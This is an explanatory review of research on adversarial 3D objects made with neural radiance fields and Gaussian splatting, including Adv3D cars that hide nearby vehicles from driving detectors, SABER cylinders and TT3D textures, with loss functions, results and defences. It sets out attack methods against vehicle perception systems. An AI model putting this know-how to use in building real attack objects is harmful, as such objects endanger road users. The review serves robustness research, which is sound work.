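# Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting as renderers for adversarial objects

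## What is an adversarial object, and what does a renderer do in making one?

An adversarial object is a physical object, such as a toy, a road sign or a car, whose colours or shape someone has optimised so that a computer vision model fails to recognise it from many viewpoints. People can usually still recognise it, though its colouring may look odd. A classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, gives it the wrong label, or a detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects in an image, draws no box around it. Researchers build such objects to measure how reliable these models are, and most recent work concerns the cameras of driving systems.

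Adversarial objects grew out of adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes to the pixels that alter a neural network's output. The effect often disappears when the image is printed and photographed from an angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the first physical objects that kept the effect when photographed from different angles. They optimised the colour pattern of a turtle so that Inception v3, a standard image classifier, would label it a rifle, a class they had picked at random. They had the turtle 3D-printed in full colour and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of them as a rifle, 16 as something else wrong, and 2 as a turtle. A baseball optimised to be labelled an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The same classifier labelled unaltered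 prints of both objects correctly every time.

Searching for such a pattern takes too many trials to paint and photograph a real turtle for each one, so the trials happen inside a renderer, a program that turns a 3D model into an image. A differentiable renderer can also compute how each pixel would change if any number in the 3D model changed slightly, and the search uses that information. At first the 3D model was always a mesh, a surface made of triangles. Since 2023 researchers have also used neural radiance fields (NeRF) and 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), two ways of reconstructing an object or a whole scene from ordinary photographs. They hope these methods will make attacks more realistic and more likely to work on vision models other than the one they were built on.

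### The optimisation loop

Nearly all of these attacks run some version of the same loop:

1. Draw a random pose for the object: where it stands, which way it faces, how far off the camera is.
2. Render the object in that pose.
3. Paste the render into a photograph or a simulated scene.
4. Run the vision model on the result and compute a loss, a number that falls as the model's output moves towards the error the attacker is after.
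5. Send the gradient of the loss back through the model, the pasting step and the renderer to the object's parameters, and shift those parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, use this sequence with a car stored as a radiance field. Their pasting step is short enough to write out. If $P$ is the rendered car, $B$ the road photograph and $M$ a mask that equals 1 where the car covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

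$$I = P \times M + B \times (1-M).$$

The loss can depend on the whole image, including other vehicles far from the car, but its gradient reaches the car only through the pixels the car covers.

Step 5 is the chain rule. With $\theta$ for the numbers that the attack may change,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta}.$$

The vision model supplies the first factor, the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the renderer supplies the second, the effect of each parameter on each pixel. With only the first factor, an attacker could find an image that causes the error but would not know what object to make to produce it.

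The parameterisation of an attack is the choice of what $\theta$ contains, such as the colours of a texture, the corner positions of a mesh, the weights of a network or the settings of a lamp. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through differentiable rendering, reviewed 28 works, 24 of them attacks. Fifteen of the works changed texture, seven changed geometry, five changed the object's pose, two changed the lighting and one changed the camera. Texture is the most common target partly because the first adversarial examples were flat images, and it is also the easiest thing to alter on a real object.

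A flat sticker can be simulated more simply, without a 3D model, by stretching, rotating and brightening the optimised picture before pasting it into an image. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested this method against photographs of printed adversarial patches on seven everyday objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. For each camera position, they predicted the result both by warping the flat patch onto the image and by embedding it in a 3DGS reconstruction of the scene. From less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off the patch's axis, the real patch succeeded in 0.19% of photographs. The warped overlay predicted 59.85%, and the 3DGS reconstruction predicted 0%. The overlay stays too legible at steep angles, where a real patch looks very narrow. The experiment covers only stickers, but the problem would probably be worse for an object that has sides and a back.

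### Averaging over poses

If the loop used a single pose, it would produce an object that works from that pose and probably no other. Athalye and colleagues therefore introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which minimises the average loss over a whole distribution of viewing conditions. In a general form the objective is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(\theta)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(t(\theta),\,t(\theta_0)\big)\Big].$$

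Here $t$ is one random set of conditions drawn from the distribution $T$ (a pose, a distance, a light level, a background), $t(\theta)$ is the image the renderer makes of the object under those conditions, $f$ is the vision model, and $y$ is the label the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible changes to the object, where $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original $\theta_0$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the turtle, $L$ was the negative log-probability of "rifle" and $d$ was a distance in a colour space that roughly follows human perception. This distance was computed between rendered images rather than texture files, because the penalty is meant to limit how different the object looks.

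No one can compute the expectation exactly, so each step estimates it from a random sample. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 renders at a time and reused up to 80% of them in the next step to save computation. For the printed objects, they added camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to $T$. A wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object. The attack was also less reliable on objects than on flat images. Over random simulated conditions, the adversarial images were classified as the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. The average was 83.4% for the 200 adversarial objects, made from ten 3D models with twenty target labels each, and a long tail of them did much worse.

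Later work still averages, but changes what the average covers. Li and colleagues average over road scenes as well as poses, so that the finished car works on more than one street. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) averages over viewpoints. It also lets the object's shape change slightly, so it adds penalties that keep the surface smooth and close to the original.

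### Surrogates, victims and scores

The loop needs the gradient of some vision model. An attacker who has that model's weights has white-box access, while one who can at most submit images and read the outputs has black-box access. Attackers with black-box access usually run the loop on a model that is available to them, the surrogate model, and then try the finished object on the model they want to fool, the victim model. Transfer means success against something that played no part in the optimisation, most often another model but sometimes another scene or renderer. Transfer is the most important result for the security of real systems, since outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial detector.

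The experiments often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of images in which the attack achieves its aim, so it depends heavily on that aim. In a hundred photographs of the printed baseball, the ASR was 59% for a targeted attack, which requires the model to return one particular wrong label, and 90% for an untargeted attack, which counts any wrong label.

Untargeted success rates can also overstate an attack's effect, because models sometimes fail on ordinary objects seen from awkward angles. Yuan and Zhang correct for this with attack gain, the ASR of the altered object minus the failure rate of the unaltered one under the same conditions. In the simulated turtle-style experiments, the classifier mislabelled the unaltered 3D models in about 31% of random views and the adversarial ones in about 99%, an attack gain of about 68 points.

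The common score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detector attaches a confidence to every box. Lowering the confidence threshold lets it find more of the real objects but also produces more false boxes. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes. A successful attack lowers mAP. Li and colleagues tested FCOS3D, a detector that estimates the 3D position of vehicles from camera images, and measured an mAP of 0.298 on clean driving photographs. The score fell to 0.124 with an adversarial car optimised against FCOS3D itself, and to 0.176 with one optimised against BEVDet, a differently built detector. The second attack therefore transferred to FCOS3D, with a weaker effect than the white-box attack but still a large one. Part of both drops is unrelated to the car's colours, because any car pasted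 into a photograph covers some of what stands behind it. mAP therefore needs a control with an unaltered car, just as ASR does.

### From meshes to radiance fields and splats

The mesh pipeline came first. An attacker takes an existing 3D model, such as a car, renders it with a differentiable mesh renderer, and optimises either the image wrapped around it or the positions of its corners. Hull and colleagues trace this work from MeshAdv (2019), which moved the corners of meshes to mislead classifiers and the detector YOLOv3, to a family of vehicle camouflages, which are textures that cover a car's surface. FCA (2022) painted an Audi inside the driving simulator CARLA, DTA (2022) projected a texture onto a Tesla, ACTIVE (2023) changed the projection to handle more complicated shapes, and RAUCA (2024) added a network that brings the surrounding light and weather into the render. Critics complain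 that mesh attacks need a ready-made 3D model. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, all seven earlier attacks start from one, which excludes any object that nobody has modelled. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) point out in *NeRF* that fitting a mesh to photographs instead is hard, because the optimisation tends to get stuck and needs a starting template with the right topology. Critics also complain that the images look synthetic; Li and colleagues describe mesh attacks as "limited in synthetic environments" and dependent on handmade models. Both complaints come from researchers proposing rival methods, and the second is a claim about results that needs testing.

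A radiance field represents a scene without surfaces. Mildenhall and colleagues train a neural network on photographs with known camera positions to predict the density at any point in space and its colour from a given direction. To compute a pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera through the scene, queries the network at points along it, and adds up the colours. 3DGS instead stores the scene as a list of splats, soft-edged ellipsoids that each have a position, scale, rotation, opacity and colour. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) uses one to five million splats for a typical scene. The renderer projects them onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back.

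The two sums for the colour $C$ of a pixel are

$$C_{\text{NeRF}}=\sum_{i}\left(1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}\right)\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)\,c_i \qquad\qquad C_{\text{3DGS}}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}\left(1-\alpha_j\right)c_i .$$

On the left, $c_i$ is the colour at the $i$-th point on the ray, $\sigma_i$ is the density there and $\delta_i$ is the spacing to the next point. On the right, $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th splat and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at this pixel, which is the splat's stored opacity multiplied by a bell curve that fades from the splat's centre. Both sums weight each colour by its opacity times the transparency of everything in front of it. They match if $\alpha_i = 1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}$ on the left, because $1-\alpha_j$ is then $e^{-\sigma_j\delta_j}$, and the product of those exponentials is the exponential of their summed exponents. Kerbl and colleagues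 write that "the image formation model is the same", though the two methods find the terms differently.

As an example of the sum for one pixel, suppose the ray meets three samples whose density times spacing is 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0. These values correspond roughly to a thin haze, a fairly solid layer and a nearly opaque one.

| Sample | Density × spacing | Own opacity | Transparency in front | Weight |
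|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 0.2 | 0.181 | 1.000 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.777 | 0.819 | 0.636 |
| 3 (farthest) | 3.0 | 0.950 | 0.183 | 0.174 |

The weights add up to 0.991, and the remaining 0.009 is the fraction of light from behind that would still get through. If the red values of the samples are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the red value of the pixel is 0.181 × 0.9 + 0.636 × 0.5 + 0.174 × 0.1, or about 0.50. Three splats with these red values, and with opacities of 0.181, 0.777 and 0.950 at this pixel, would give the same answer.

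For an attack, the weights in the last column also serve as gradients. The pixel is a weighted sum of the colours, so a sample's weight is the gradient of the pixel with respect to that sample's colour. Raising the red value of the third sample by 0.1 raises the pixel's red value by 0.0174. The third sample is behind two others, but it is almost solid, so it receives nearly as much gradient as the haze at the front. A fourth sample behind it could receive at most 0.009.

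For a fixed pose, Athalye and colleagues wrote their textured-mesh renderer as $Mx+b$, where each pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours $x$ plus a background. A radiance field or splat scene with fixed geometry has the same form, and the weights in the table are one row of $M$. An opaque mesh gives weight only to the surface the camera can see, but in a radiance field or splat scene, partly hidden matter still receives gradient. The optimisation can therefore put colour into haze above the surface or layers beneath it, neither of which exists in a coat of paint. Kerbl and colleagues deliberately designed their renderer to send gradient to every splat blended into a pixel, with no cap on the number, stopping only where the accumulated opacity has saturated.

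Density has a less simple effect than colour, because raising the second sample's density adds more of its own colour but also dims the third. Against a black background, the gradient of the pixel with respect to the second sample's density times spacing is $0.183\,c_2-0.174\,c_3$. This is about 0.074 with the red values above, and it turns negative if the third sample is bright enough. Li and colleagues hold density fixed and optimise only colour, on the grounds that a changed shape is hard to reproduce on a real car.

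The two representations also differ in how an attack changes a colour. Each splat stores its colour as a few numbers, since the colour can vary with the viewing direction, and the attack can change those numbers directly. A NeRF computes colour with a network, so the gradient has to continue into the network's weights or inputs, and a change there alters the colour at many points at once.

NeRFs and 3DGS also differ in speed, which matters because EOT needs many renders. In the comparison by Kerbl and colleagues, Mip-NeRF360, then the NeRF variant with the best image quality, trained for 48 hours and took about 10 seconds to render each frame. 3DGS matched its quality after well under an hour of training and rendered more than 130 frames a second. At these rates, an attack of a thousand steps with 40 renders each would need over four and a half days of rendering with Mip-NeRF360 and about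 five minutes with 3DGS, not counting backward passes. Faster NeRF variants fell in between. The basic version of InstantNGP, for example, rendered roughly 3 to 17 frames a second, with lower image quality.

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) was the first work in this field to use NeRF. It trained radiance fields of ordinary objects, froze them, and searched for camera positions from which image classifiers mislabel the objects. Backpropagating through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a single image of 400 by 400 pixels, so *ViewFool* estimated the search direction from forward renders alone. A year later, Li and colleagues backpropagated through the renderer to optimise the object itself.

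## How is a car stored as a radiance field made to hide the vehicles around it?

The object that Li and colleagues optimised in *Adv3D* is a car, coloured so that a detector misses the other vehicles in the scene. Nobody has to touch those vehicles. Some earlier attacks hid a vehicle by placing an adversarial shape on its roof, which an attacker could only do with access to it. In *Adv3D* the altered car only has to stand somewhere in front of the camera. (An unrelated 2023 paper by Sarva and others, about vehicle shapes that cause errors in a simulated driving system, is also titled *Adv3D*.)

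### The starting car

The attack needs a 3D car whose colours can change while its shape stays the same. Li and colleagues took theirs from a generator they had built earlier to produce training data for detectors. *Lift3D* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes this generator, which starts from StyleGAN2, a neural network that produces realistic pictures of cars that do not exist. StyleGAN2 has no explicit 3D model, but sixteen groups of numbers control its output, and the first eight mostly determine the viewpoint. The researchers rendered a ready-made mesh car from 200 known viewpoints and searched for the settings that reproduced each render. They then combined these viewpoint settings with random values for the other eight groups to produce 200 pictures of each of 1,000 cars.

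One radiance field network learned all of these cars. Each car has its own latent code, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. The network turns this code into three flat grids of features at right angles to one another. To find the density and colour at a point, it looks up the features at the point's position on each grid, adds them and passes the sum through a small network. The researchers shared one network among the cars because StyleGAN2's pictures of a single car are not fully consistent, and what the cars have in common helps to correct the errors.

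Li and colleagues argue for NeRF partly because its images come "directly from real-world reconstruction", but the car in *Adv3D* comes from synthetic photographs and is not a reconstruction of a real vehicle. *Lift3D* provides better evidence of the car's realism, because it tested whether such cars are useful for training. Pasting them with correct labels into KITTI, a set of driving photographs, raised a detector's average precision on cars of moderate difficulty from 15.5% to 18.1%, while mesh cars raised it only to 15.8%. However, the test used 20 mesh models, whereas the generator offered 1,000 cars, so variety could account for some of the difference.

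### From a texture code to a road scene

*Adv3D* splits the latent code in two, so that one part controls density and the other controls colour. At a point $r$,

$$\sigma = f(z_{\text{shape}},\,r), \qquad c = f(z_{\text{tex}},\,r).$$

The attack keeps $z_{\text{shape}}$ fixed and changes only $z_{\text{tex}}$. Fixing the shape probably weakens the attack only a little, judging by results from a later attack by a different group. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) optimised mesh cylinders that stand beside vehicles and hide them from detectors. With plain grey cylinders in the scenes, the detector BEVDet had an mAP of 0.263. Optimising only the cylinders' shape lowered this to 0.252, while optimising only their colours lowered it to 0.136.

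Li and colleagues also leave the viewing direction out of the network's input. Each point on the car then has the same colour from every side, as matt paint does, so the attack cannot use reflections, which a printer could not reproduce.

Each training step draws a random position and heading for the car on a flat area of ground in front of the camera. These define a 3D box that fits tightly around the car. For each pixel, the renderer computes where the ray enters and leaves the box and takes samples only between those two points. If a ray spends 1.8 metres inside the box and the renderer takes 64 samples, they are about 3 centimetres apart, whereas the same number spread over 50 metres of road would be 78 centimetres apart. The box also keeps the car's coloured matter from spreading into the surrounding air or onto the road.

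Before querying the network, the renderer converts each sample into the car's own coordinates, which run from −1 to 1 along each side of the box. If the car is 4.6 metres long, a point 1.15 metres ahead of its centre has a lengthwise coordinate of 0.5, wherever the car is and whichever way it faces. The gradients from thousands of poses therefore apply to the same points on the car.

An attacker may want to recolour only a door or the rear. To allow this, Li and colleagues retrained the generator on pictures from EditGAN, an image generator that also labels the parts of the car. The retrained radiance field predicts a part label for each point as well as its colour and density. The renderer queries the network twice, once with the original texture code and once with the adversarial one, and uses the adversarial colour only where the label matches the chosen part.

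As its last step, the renderer pastes the car into a photograph from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by a car whose six cameras together cover all directions. Li and colleagues optimised the texture on the 700 training scenes and measured its effect on 150 others.

### Lowering every confidence

The loss depends on the detector's confidence $P$ in the boxes it predicts. With $x$ for a road photograph, $b$ for the pose of the car and $I$ for the pasted image, the attack looks for

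$$z_{\text{tex}}^{*}=\arg\min_{z_{\text{tex}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log\big(1-P(I(x,b,z_{\text{tex}}))\big)\big].$$

This is expectation over transformation, taken over both poses and scenes. The loss is near zero when the detector has no confidence in a box and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1.

Detectors commonly compute confidence from a raw score $s$ as $P = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$ is then $P$. A box with a confidence of 0.6 therefore contributes twelve times as much gradient to the texture as a box at 0.05, so the optimisation concentrates on the objects the detector is most confident about.

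The loss does not distinguish real objects from false boxes, so an attacker needs the detector's weights but no labels for the photographs. Because the loss also treats the pasted car like the others, the car tends to hide itself. The detector often still recognises the car when little of the adversarial texture is visible, but the car's own box can disappear along with the rest when more of the texture shows.

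A patch of colour in one part of the image can affect boxes elsewhere because a detector's network combines information from large areas of the image. Many recent detectors also merge the features from all the cameras into one bird's-eye-view (BEV) map of the ground. In a physical trial of *SABER*, a printed cylinder visible only to the right-hand camera changed the boxes in the left-hand view. *SABER* suggests that detectors rely too much on which objects usually appear together, and notes that some of its optimised objects developed patterns resembling pedestrians and traffic cones. This reading of the patterns is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately.

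### Results on six detectors

For each of six detectors, Li and colleagues optimised the whole surface of a separate car against that detector. FCOS3D, PGD-Det and DETR3D work from the camera's view, and the other three build a bird's-eye view.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.298 | 0.127 | 57% |
| PGD-Det | 0.317 | 0.132 | 58% |
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.134 | 61% |
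| BEVDet | 0.308 | 0.133 | 57% |
| BEVFormer-Tiny | 0.252 | 0.122 | 52% |
| BEVFormer-Base | 0.417 | 0.238 | 43% |

(Other experiments in the same paper give 0.307 and 0.132 for BEVDet and 0.124 for FCOS3D under attack.)

These large effects are stronger evidence than the paper's example pictures. In one picture, the detector's confidence in some vehicles falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and their boxes disappear because the display threshold is 0.6. A lower threshold would show them again. But mAP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so lowering every confidence in the same proportion would not change it as long as the detector still output the boxes. For mAP to fall by half, the boxes around many real objects must have dropped below false boxes in the ranking or out of the output altogether.

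BEVFormer-Base lost the smallest share. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over BEVFormer-Tiny to a larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the images. BEVFormer-Base uses ResNet101 and BEVFormer-Tiny uses ResNet50. Their table gives little support for this explanation, because FCOS3D, PGD-Det and DETR3D also use ResNet101 and all three lost a larger share than BEVFormer-Tiny did.

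### How much of the drop comes from the texture?

Any pasted car would cause part of the drop, because it covers other objects. The pasted car also has no label in the dataset, so a correct box around it counts as a false positive.

Li and colleagues measured this on BEVDet by pasting in the car with its original texture. They also tested cars with only one adversarial part. They report both mAP and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's position, size, heading and other properties.

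| Test images | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| No pasted car | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| Car with original texture | 0.234 | 0.302 |
| Adversarial front | 0.148 | 0.267 |
| Adversarial side | 0.149 | 0.265 |
| Adversarial rear | 0.151 | 0.268 |
| Whole car adversarial | 0.132 | 0.224 |

The unmodified car accounts for 0.073 of the 0.175 drop in mAP, or about 42%, and the texture accounts for the other 0.102. The unmodified car accounts for 51% of the drop in NDS. The other five detectors have no control with the unmodified car, so their losses can't be divided this way.

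The 58% may underestimate how well the texture hides other objects. When an adversarial car hides itself, the detector no longer draws a false box around it, which raises mAP slightly and offsets some of the drop. Those false boxes remain in the control run.

Relative to the control, recolouring only one part of the car achieves 81% to 84% of the effect that recolouring the whole car has on mAP, but only 44% to 47% of the effect on NDS. Li and colleagues call the loss in performance slight, which fits the mAP result but not the NDS result. The paper does not explain why recolouring the rear works about as well as recolouring the side, even though the rear is hidden when the car is seen from the front.

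*SABER* attributes the large drop in the control to the test design. According to *SABER*, *Adv3D* pastes two cars into each camera view, which with six cameras would mean up to twelve cars around the vehicle. The pasting formula also does not account for depth, so a pasted car covers any pedestrian it overlaps, even one closer to the camera.

*SABER* tests its own attack with and without correct occlusion. It measures the share of vehicles that a detector finds beside a plain cylinder but misses beside an adversarial one. Correct occlusion reduced that share from 61% to 45% for BEVDet and from 41% to 25% for BEVFormer. These tests used up to 15 small cylinders close to the target vehicles, so the figures do not apply directly to a car. Still, *Adv3D* has no such correction, so its results are probably also too high.

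### Distance and rotation

To find out where the car works best, Li and colleagues divided an area 10 metres wide, from 10 to 15 metres ahead of the camera, into 100 cells. For each cell, they placed one adversarial car per image there, with a random heading, and measured the relative drop in BEVDet's mAP. They ran a similar test on 30 ranges of heading. The drop exceeded 30% everywhere, but it was larger when the car was close and when it was sideways to the camera.

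They explain this by saying that the effect grows with the car's area in the image. A car 15 metres away covers about 44% as many pixels as the same car at 10 metres, and a car seen from the side covers more than one seen from behind. This is reasonable, but a car that takes up more of the image also blocks more of the scene, and they did not repeat each position with an unmodified car. In the part experiment, unmodified cars alone lowered mAP by 24%, though probably with more cars in each image. Occlusion could therefore account for much of the drop of just over 30% in the weakest cells. The test covered only five metres of depth, so it cannot show how quickly the effect fades beyond 15 metres.

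*Adv3D* and *SABER* both hide distant vehicles more easily than close ones, which a driver has less time to avoid. *SABER* measured this by counting only vehicles that BEVDet had found with the unoptimised object in place. *Adv3D* hid 30% of vehicles less than 20 metres from the camera car, 49% of those between 20 and 40 metres away, and 54% of those between 40 and 60 metres away. *SABER* hid 37%, 78% and 93% at the same distances.

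### Training the detector on the rendered car

Adversarial training is the usual defence against such attacks. In its standard form, each training step runs an attack against the current detector, then trains the detector to withstand it. Li and colleagues considered their attack too computationally demanding to repeat inside a training loop. Later objects take no less computation to optimise. *SABER* took between 14 and 57 hours per object on eight graphics processors, depending on the detector. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 hours on one processor for the mesh-based car camouflage in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*.

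Li and colleagues optimised one adversarial car in advance, stored many renders of it, and pasted them into training images with a probability of 30%. They tested the trained detector on clean images, images with the same adversarial car, and images with another car optimised in the same way.

| Test images | mAP, ordinary training | mAP, training with rendered car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.248 | 0.255 |
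| Same adversarial car | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| Different adversarial car | not reported | 0.130 |

The detector became more resistant to the car in its training data, but with a different car it scored no better than an ordinarily trained detector under attack, apparently because it had learned to cope with only one pattern. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed car and suggest that future work find a way to update the attack during training.

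The table also lists a clean score of 0.248 for the ordinary detector, although BEVDet scores 0.307 elsewhere in the paper, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the score under attack is 0.132, the same as in the part experiment, where the clean score was 0.307. If the 0.132 came from that stronger detector, the gain from 0.132 to 0.181 is between two detectors that differ in more than adversarial training.

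The small improvement on clean images, from 0.248 to 0.255, may not come from the adversarial texture. *Lift3D* had already raised FCOS3D's mAP from 0.136 to 0.146 by adding ordinary generated cars to a tenth of the nuScenes training data, which even improved detection of pedestrians and buses. To separate the effect of the texture from the effect of adding cars, Li and colleagues would have needed to train another detector with the unmodified car.

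*SABER*, a newer paper, tried a related defence. It fine-tuned BEVDet on data in which 10% of the images had small adversarial changes to individual pixels, which take much less computation than an adversarial 3D object. It then inserted cylinders optimised against the original BEVDet. With correct occlusion, the cylinders' adversarial colours and shape lowered the fine-tuned detector's mAP by 30%, from 0.251 to 0.176, compared with 42% for the original detector. The training therefore helped somewhat, but it also lowered the clean score from 0.309 to 0.284. An attacker who optimised new cylinders against the fine-tuned detector would probably do more damage.

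A more informative test would train a detector on many different rendered adversarial objects, then attack it with new objects optimised against the trained detector. *SABER* does not include this test. Neither does *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a more recent attack using flat Gaussian splats and proposes no defence.

### Limits of the 2023 results

Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily notice the adversarial texture, even when it covers only part of the car. They also acknowledge that the lighting on the car doesn't match the photograph, because the car and the road scene come from different sources. *Lift3D* had the same lighting problem, but it added a shadow beneath each car, which the pasting formula in *Adv3D* does not include. A texture optimised under the wrong light may work less well on a real street. Li and colleagues show a real-world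 reproduction in a video but report no measurements from it in the paper.

The six detectors date from 2021 and 2022, so we can learn little from the numbers in *Adv3D* about the systems that car makers use now. But newer research detectors are still vulnerable. *SABER* also attacked GeoBEV, published in 2025, which learns from laser measurements during training but uses only cameras afterwards. With correct occlusion, GeoBEV's mAP was 0.430 on clean images, 0.391 with plain cylinders and 0.226 with adversarial ones.

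Many detectors also use earlier frames, but *Adv3D* picks the car's position at random in each frame. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of earlier frames with an adversarial traffic cone designed to keep BEVFormer from detecting the cone itself. They kept the current image the same and changed only the cone in the preceding frames. BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone was 0.24 when those frames showed an ordinary cone and 0.10 when they showed the adversarial one.

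Adding a laser scanner (LiDAR) can also help. In the same study, recolouring the cone without changing its shape reduced DeepInteraction's confidence by 95% but BEVFusion's by only 17%, although both detectors combine cameras with LiDAR.

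## Why change the weights of a radiance field instead of the colours of a mesh?

*Adv3D* changes the code that goes into a trained network and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the weights. Their method, TT3D ("transferable targeted 3D"), is designed to produce targeted attacks that transfer between image classifiers. This is harder than transferring an untargeted attack because every classifier has to make the same mistake.

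Huang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on meshes failed to transfer to other models because of overfitting. A mesh has thousands of vertices, the corners of its triangles, and if each has its own colour, the optimisation can find a pattern that works only on the surrogate model. TT3D therefore adjusts the weights of a radiance field from which all the colours are computed, rather than adjusting vertex colours directly. Huang and colleagues first posted the work in December 2023 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. The eleven classifiers they tested were published between 2014 and 2021, so the success rates below are weak evidence about newer vision models.

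### From photographs to a coloured mesh

TT3D starts with a few photographs of an object from different sides and fits a grid-based NeRF to them, using the design known as Instant-NGP. This kind of radiance field stores short lists of numbers, called features, at the corners of a 3D grid. To find the colour at a point $x$, it interpolates between the features at the surrounding corners and passes the result through a small network:

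$$c(x) = M_{\text{tex}}\big(G_{\text{tex}}(x;\,\Theta_G);\,\Theta_M\big).$$

Here $G_{\text{tex}}$ is the appearance grid, which stores features $\Theta_G$, and $M_{\text{tex}}$ is the colour network, with weights $\Theta_M$. A separate grid and network give the density, so an attack can change the colours without moving the surface. As in *Adv3D*, colour does not depend on the viewing direction.

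An algorithm called marching cubes then turns the density into a mesh. It divides space into small cubes, reads the density at their corners and places triangles wherever the density crosses a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 5 and two neighbouring corners have densities of 2 and 10, the surface cuts the edge three eighths of the way from the first corner to the second. Each vertex of the mesh gets the colour that the radiance field gives at its position.

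At every step of the attack, TT3D recomputes the vertex colours from the grid and the network, then draws the mesh with Nvdiffrast. Nvdiffrast is a differentiable rasteriser, a conventional mesh renderer that finds the front triangle at each pixel and blends the colours of its three corners, without summing colours along rays. TT3D therefore uses the radiance field to parameterise the vertex colours, and renders them with the same general kind of renderer as earlier mesh attacks. Its results are evidence about how to search for a texture, but not about whether neural renders are more realistic.

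This arrangement needs only one network query per vertex, whereas rendering a 400 by 400 image with 64 samples per ray would take about ten million. Only the surface has colour, so none of the pattern can end up in haze or hidden layers. The output is already a mesh, which a colour 3D printer can reproduce once its colours are baked into a texture image.

### The objective and its four penalties

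The attack looks for the vertex positions $\mathcal{V}^*$ and the weights $\Theta_G^*$ and $\Theta_M^*$ that solve

$$\min_{\mathcal{V}^*,\,\Theta_G^*,\,\Theta_M^*}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[L_f\big(\hat I_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv}),\,y^*\big)\Big]+\beta\,R(\mathcal{M}_{adv},\mathcal{M}).$$

$\hat I_v$ is the render of the altered mesh $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$ from a random viewpoint $v$, and $L_f$ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target label $y^*$. For objects that will be printed, the expectation also covers random poses and distances, and changes of contrast and blur in the finished image. $R$ measures how far the altered mesh has moved from the original $\mathcal{M}$. It is a weighted sum of four penalties:

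| Penalty | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Image distance | Squared difference between renders of the altered and original mesh from the same viewpoints | 1 |
| Chamfer distance | Distance from each vertex to the nearest vertex of the other mesh, in both directions | 3,000 |
| Laplacian smoothing | How far each vertex lies from the average position of its neighbours | 0.001 |
| Edge length | Length of the triangles' edges | 0.01 |

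Only the image distance limits how much the colours change. The Chamfer distance keeps vertices near where they started, and the other two keep the surface smooth and stop it from folding through itself. The four quantities have very different sizes, so their weights don't show their relative importance. Distances between vertices that have hardly moved are tiny and need a large multiplier to have any effect.

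TT3D directly changes only the vertex positions. Huang and colleagues explain that adjusting the weights behind the density deforms the object badly. Keeping the object near its original shape would also require running marching cubes repeatedly during the optimisation, which would take too long. They instead keep the connections between vertices fixed and let the vertices move a little.

### What shared weights do to a texture

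A single gradient step shows the difference between the two parameterisations. If the attack adjusts vertex colours directly, the colour $c_i$ of vertex $i$ (in one channel, say red) changes by

$$\Delta c_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. No other vertex enters into it. If the attack adjusts shared weights $\theta$ by plain gradient descent, then for a small step

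$$\Delta c_i \approx -\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j},\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial\theta}.$$

The number $K_{ij}$ is large when the colours of vertices $i$ and $j$ depend on the same weights in the same way. Each colour then changes according to a blend of the loss gradients at many vertices.

In a toy case with no network, two grid corners store brightness values $A$ and $B$, and two vertices lie 40% and 60% of the way from the first corner to the second. The first vertex has brightness $0.6A+0.4B$ and the second $0.4A+0.6B$, so $K$ is 0.52 for each vertex with itself and 0.48 between the two. A gradient step that would brighten two independently coloured vertices by one unit each has the same effect here. But a step that would brighten one and darken the other by one unit changes each by only 0.04 units. Sharing the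 corner values therefore makes fine contrast between neighbouring vertices 25 times slower to learn than a broad patch of colour.

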